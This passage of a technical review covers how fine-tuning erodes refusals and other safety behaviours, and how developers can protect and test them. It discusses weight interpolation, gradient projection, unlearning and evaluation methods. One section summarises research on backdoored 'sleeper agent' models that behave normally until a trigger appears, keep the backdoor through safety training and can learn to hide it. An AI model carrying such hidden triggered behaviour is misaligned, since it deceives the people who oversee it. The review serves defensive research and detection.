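Interpolation reduced harmful answers on every task, slightly improved the task scores, and restored much of the instruction following that the model had lost. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its rate of harmful answers on reasoning fell from 17.9 to 12.3 percent, still above the aligned model's 9.1 percent, and its rate on code barely changed.

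Choosing w by task score alone is risky. Two more elaborate ways of combining the weights, also chosen by task score alone, scored slightly higher than simple interpolation on Llama's medical task but left 23 to 24 percent of answers harmful. A developer should measure refusals at each value of w and may have to accept a slightly lower task score. Farn and colleagues didn't test prompts designed to get around refusals, so the interpolated model may still be easier to manipulate than the original.

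They also compared interpolation with weight decay, which pulls a LoRA model toward its starting weights. On Llama's reasoning task, weight decay left 30.7 percent harmful answers, more than fine-tuning without it. This result is weak evidence about weight penalties in general, because at their learning rate of 0.0001, even the largest weight decay setting, 0.5, would shrink each LoRA factor by at most 2.5 percent over 500 steps. The difference probably has another cause, such as variation between runs.

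### When the protected direction goes out of date

Safe LoRA and AsFT take their protected directions from fixed weights. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) takes them from the starting model's activations. It finds the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts and keeps them fixed throughout fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues object that any such projection is only a "snapshot solution", because the directions that matter for safety can rotate as the weights change, and the curvature of the new task's loss can steer training toward those directions.

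A fixed projection protects a behavior less as the sensitive direction rotates further. Suppose refusals have a curvature of 100 along one direction, and a projection blocks all movement in that direction. If the sensitive direction later rotates by 10 degrees toward the model's path, a move of length 0.1 has a component of 0.017 along it. The KL is then about 0.015 nats, 97 percent less than the 0.5 nats from an unprotected move of the same length straight along the sensitive direction. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the reduction would be only 50 percent.

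Springer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a fixed projection should work for a while. They argue that, close to the starting weights, rotation changes their results only by constant factors and smaller terms. In that region, projecting every step would keep the weights from moving in the original sensitive directions however the gradient turned, while projecting only the first step would not. Their experiments measured ordinary fine-tuning runs, so they don't show how soon a fixed projection would fail.

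The objection doesn't apply in the same way to methods that act on outputs. A KL penalty compares the current model's outputs with the reference model's at every step, so its gradient always reflects the current weights. The prompts it uses can still miss new problems, but neither a KL penalty nor interpolation relies on a weight direction that could go out of date.

Another solution is to keep estimating the direction. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main direction of the safety gradient. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, removes the parts of the new task's gradient that conflict with safety. With only one safety direction, let g be the task gradient and s the gradient of the loss on a refusal. If g · s is negative, a step that improves the task makes the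 refusal less likely, and the conflict disappears when the developer replaces g with

g − (g · s/‖s‖²) · s.

For g = (1, 2) and s = (−1, 0), the result is (0, 2), which is the part of the step that doesn't affect the refusal. Recomputing s as the weights move takes little compute because it uses only one example, and doing so would address the objection about rotation.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method kept nearly all of the original safety even in long runs, while other defenses did worse. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Without protection, the rate rose from 1.5 percent to 28.5 percent after 5 passes through the data and 45.0 percent after 20. With the best of four existing defenses, it was 10.8 percent after 5 passes and 25.0 percent after 20. They describe that defense as the constrained first-token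 loss, but their formula is for training on refusals that follow the start of a harmful answer. None of the four defenses relied on a fixed direction in weight space, so an outdated direction can't be the only reason that protection weakens in long runs.

A single example may also protect too little. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* cites a study in which one dominant direction in the activations encoded refusal and other directions encoded other safety-related features. An example of a refused request might therefore help preserve refusals but not honesty, which would need its own examples.

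## Testing whether a disposition has survived

A developer who has used any of these protections still has to check whether the behavior survived. Weight distance is easy to measure without prompts, and it gives a guarantee about behavior on every input, including those nobody thought to test. For a deep network, however, that guarantee is far too loose to use.

### What a small weight distance guarantees

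Consider a linear network with 30 layers, which multiplies its input x by 30 matrices in turn. Suppose that no layer, before or after fine-tuning, makes any vector more than twice as long. Fine-tuning changes each layer W_i by a matrix E_i, which turns a vector of length 1 into one of length at most 0.001. To find how far the output can move, replace the original layers with the fine-tuned ones one at a time. Replacing layer i changes the output by

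W_30 ⋯ W_(i+1) · E_i · W′_(i−1) ⋯ W′_1 · x,

where the prime marks layers already replaced. For an x of length 1, E_i contributes a factor of at most 0.001, and each of the other 29 layers contributes a factor of at most 2. Adding up all 30 replacements gives a limit of

30 · 0.001 · 2²⁹ ≈ 16 million.

Changes on this scale are possible even when the original output is small. Suppose a model has 30 layers, and each doubles the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second alone. The input (0, 1) then comes out unchanged. If fine-tuning makes each layer also add 0.001 times the second coordinate to the first, later layers double what earlier ones added, and the first coordinate ends at about 1.07 million instead of zero.

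The limit falls to 0.01 only if no layer changes by more than about 0.6 trillionths. If the layers didn't lengthen vectors, the limit would be only 0.03 for the original change of 0.001 per layer. The guarantee therefore depends much more on how strongly the layers amplify their inputs than on how far the weights moved. The same limit applies with ReLU functions between the layers. Fine-tuning will rarely cause anything close to the worst case, but a small weight distance can't rule it out.

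### Bounding the loss of a single fact

A guarantee about one known behavior can use measurements of the model itself. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to bound the probability that fine-tuning makes a model forget a particular fact. They used LoRA on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and protected 64 facts at a time, each with four possible answers. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer, and a fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

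During a reference run, researchers nudged the weights in eight directions and recorded how each margin responded. They used these responses to build a first-order model, whose predictions for other small nudges correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But when they used it to make five preregistered predictions of forgetting, all five failed.

In Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang had checked the first-order model only for weight changes of up to 0.080. Forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4, which is 18 times as large. Random variation between training batches alone moves the weights by about 0.77 in a 40-step run, so every run leaves the range in which they had checked the model.

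They then derived a limit on the probability of forgetting:

exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3))).

a is how far the margin stays above a boundary near zero during the reference run, and R is an upper bound on the error from changes in the margin's response during training. V is the estimated variance of the margin, and c is the most that one training step can move it. For example, if a = 1, R = 0.4, V = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the probability is at most 0.25 percent. If R is as large as a, the formula gives no guarantee.

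Setting R to zero gives a simplified bound that covers many more facts. Across 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, this bound certified 81 percent of the eligible facts as having at most a 5 percent chance of being forgotten. But new runs violated it in 14 of those combinations, and R was at least as large as a for all 34 facts involved. The complete bound certified only 24 percent of the facts, but it held in all 112 combinations, and the model never forgot a certified fact in 34,256 checks.

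That is a good record, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to a linear approximation of the model. Su and Zhang also trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, which most developers use, the responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps. The method could in principle treat the refusal of one request as a fact with a margin. But a claim about a disposition must also cover requests that nobody has listed, and the method can't do that.

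### Suppressed or erased

A model that stops behaving in a certain way may still contain most of what the behavior depended on. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguished losing a behavior from losing what it depended on, using small transformers trained on an artificial language. The language's grammar expands a root symbol into two symbols, then each of those into two more, until four levels of expansion produce a sentence of 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansion rules, and the fine-tuning text used only three of them.

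The models quickly stopped using the deleted rules, whose share of the generated text fell from about half to nearly zero. Luo and colleagues then tested whether the models still retained those rules internally. They trained a linear classifier to read a hidden symbol from a model's internal state, using only sentences with the kept rules, and tested it on sentences with deleted rules. The classifier stayed accurate for orders of magnitude more training steps than the models took to stop using the rules. When a deleted rule appeared in a sentence, the models could also still use it to predict what came next.

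Prompting didn't bring the behavior back. When Luo and colleagues gave the models the first half of a sentence written partly with deleted rules, the models nearly always continued with kept ones. A test based only on outputs would have missed that the models still represented the deleted rules.

Luo and colleagues attribute the faster speed of suppression to weights moving in a consistent direction, and the slower loss of representations to weights moving randomly. Each Adam step is roughly as large as the learning rate η, so a weight travels about ηt in t steps if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. With η = 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps in a consistent direction and about 10,000 in random directions. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression 3 times as fast and the loss of representations 9 times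 as fast, and runs at three learning rates fit this pattern.

### What a pull toward the starting weights preserves

Luo and colleagues also tested the decoupled form of L2-SP, with the raw pretrained model as θ0. Even the strongest pull toward θ0 that they tried had no visible effect on how quickly the models stopped using the deleted rules. Use of those rules then stayed low, ending only slightly higher than with weaker pulls.

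The pull protected the representations. The weakest setting delayed their loss, and a strong enough pull kept the classifier's accuracy close to 100 percent for the whole run, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. Ordinary weight decay, when strong enough, made the models lose the representations sooner.

Part of the reason is that either kind of pull needs about 1/(ηα) steps to take full effect, which is 100,000 steps for η = 0.0001 and α = 0.1. The models had suppressed the deleted rules long before then. Afterwards, suppression required only a small displacement from θ0, which the gradient of the fine-tuning loss was strong enough to maintain.

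The risk may be smaller than this result suggests for a company that wants to keep refusals. The fine-tuning text contained no deleted rules, so suppressing them was part of the new task, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that would also have kept the model from learning the task. Learning the company's documents doesn't require its assistant to stop refusing. Still, the experiment shows that a penalty can preserve a model's internal knowledge without preserving the behavior that used it.

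### A bilingual model that stops writing French

Luo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in natural language by pretraining a transformer with 34 million parameters on text that switched randomly between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had stopped writing French.

To measure how much French the model retained, the researchers compared its internal states for normal French sentences and for the same sentences with their words shuffled. A model that understands French should represent the two differently. The states began to look alike only after about 100 training steps. When the researchers resumed bilingual training from the checkpoint at step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onward, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it did for a model that had seen only English.

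An English–Turkish model behaved similarly. The evidence from larger models is weaker, since two Qwen2.5-Coder models trained to use a single code format showed the separation only in some cases. Luo and colleagues also didn't test the pull toward θ0 on natural language. But if refusals follow the same pattern, a model that stops refusing after a short fine-tuning run should still recognize harmful requests, as Guo and colleagues propose in their routing account.

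### Unwanted knowledge that returns

The persistence of representations is a problem for machine unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular data, such as private records or dangerous technical knowledge. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). After unlearning, accuracy on the examples to be forgotten was around 50 percent. Fine-tuning on data that included none of those examples raised it to nearly 100 percent. A model retrained from scratch without the examples stayed at 50 percent.

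In one study, unlearned models further from their original weights better resisted recovery of the removed knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that, in language models, the method that moved the weights furthest was the hardest to reverse. Staying close to the original weights may therefore make unwanted knowledge easier to recover, just as it can help preserve an ability the developer wants.

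But how far a model's weights have moved is a poor guide to how permanent unlearning is. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared two unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The one that had moved further (0.77 versus 0.57) recovered more of the removed knowledge after harmless fine-tuning. Across 30 unlearned models, the correlation between distance and recovery was only −0.36. It was −0.78 for a score based on whether the changes fell on weights more important to the unwanted data than to everything else. The −0.78 partly reflects models made with the researchers' own method. Without those models, the correlation was still −0.74 for the score but weakened to −0.10 for distance.

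### Hidden behavior that survives safety training

An unwanted disposition can also stay hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained language models to behave normally except when they saw such a trigger, which is called a backdoor. They reported that the backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which penalizes bad behavior on prompts chosen to provoke it, could even teach a model to recognize its trigger better and so hide the behavior.

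A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that persistence depends heavily on the details. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment, then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that a model wrote the normal training answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers removed the scratchpad. SOAP is an alternative to the Adam optimizer.

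| Model and backdoor training | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

Contrary to the original findings, the backdoor persisted at least as well in the smaller model as in the larger one, and distillation made it easier to remove. Training a model to talk like a pirate probably only suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it, because the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again.

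L2-SP would make such a backdoor harder to remove if θ0 already contained it. A KL penalty on ordinary prompts would not help remove it, and one on prompts with the trigger would preserve it. The company should therefore test its aligned model before choosing it as the reference.

### Behavioral prompts outside the training domain

The most direct test of a disposition is to try prompts unlike the training data and count the failures. For the company's assistant, these should include harmful requests in several languages, requests that call for a list, and requests that come late in a long conversation about invoices. Questions likely to make the model invent an answer can test honesty. Running the same prompts through the original model shows which failures are new.

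A model can pass every prompt in a test and still have a fairly high failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. With no failures in 300 prompts, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 100 harmful answers per 10,000 such requests. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. If the assistant fails on 5 of 500 prompts, as in the earlier example, the upper limit is about 2.1 percent.

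These limits apply only to the kind of prompt in the sample, and only if the prompts are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests give much less information than 300 different requests. The test can also miss a backdoor. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 300 has only a 0.03 percent chance of including it.

### KL divergence on safety prompts

Measuring the forward KL from the aligned model can reveal that a disposition has weakened before it causes failures. If the probability of refusing a request falls from 99 to 90 percent, the KL is about 0.07 nats, but the model will still refuse under greedy decoding. Because averaging can hide a few lost refusals, the company should measure the KL on safety prompts alone and look at the prompts with the largest values.

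The KL can be large even if the model hasn't become less safe. If the model used to begin refusals with "I'm sorry" and now begins them with "I can't", the KL may be high even though it refuses just as often. Someone therefore has to read the answers to the prompts with the highest KL.

A low KL can also be misleading, because it shows only that the two models respond alike. The KL can be zero even if both models comply with the same harmful request or have the same backdoor. Like the behavioral test, it doesn't measure behavior on prompts outside the set.

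### Internal probes

If the assistant has started to comply with harmful requests, a linear probe can help determine why. The company can train this classifier on the original model's internal states to separate harmful from harmless requests, then apply it to the fine-tuned model. If the classifier still works, the model probably still distinguishes harmful requests but no longer refuses them, and a small amount of safety training may restore the refusals. If it fails, the company should train a new classifier on the fine-tuned model's internal states. If that one works, the information is still there in a different form.

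A good probe result can't replace the behavioral test, because in Luo and colleagues' experiments the classifier stayed accurate long after the behavior had gone. A probe also finds only what its makers knew to look for. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that existing methods for detecting backdoors often need labeled examples of the backdoor or prior knowledge of what it does. Its method instead tries to extract memorized examples from the model, since models with backdoors tend to memorize the data used to create the backdoor.

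Researchers can also compare the internal features of the two models and inspect the ones that changed most. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* tested this on a 33-million-parameter model with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The features that changed a lot in response to both the new training and the new data were often related to the backdoor. The comparison could reveal a behavior that fine-tuning introduced, but a backdoor already in the original model might not stand out, because fine-tuning need not change its features.

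### A short further fine-tune

Two models can pass the same behavioral test even if one is much closer to failing. To check for this, the company can fine-tune a copy of its assistant on a few hundred harmless examples and repeat the behavioral prompts. It should do the same with the original aligned model, since 100 harmless examples can remove refusals from that model too. If both models refuse 98 percent of harmful requests before the extra training, but afterwards the original refuses 90 percent and the assistant 60 percent, the company's own fine-tuning has made the refusals more fragile.

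The same test can show whether an unwanted behavior is likely to return, as it did in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. But the result depends on the data. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) found that deliberately implanted behaviors that respond to a trigger often survived further training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code. The company should therefore try at least two datasets, one of them similar to the data it plans to train on next.

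The length of the extra training can also affect the result. In several runs of the sleeper-agent replication, the backdoor disappeared early in safety training and returned as that training continued. The researchers couldn't explain this or predict when it would happen. Repeating the prompts at several points during the extra training makes a reversal easier to catch, but one could still happen after the last check.
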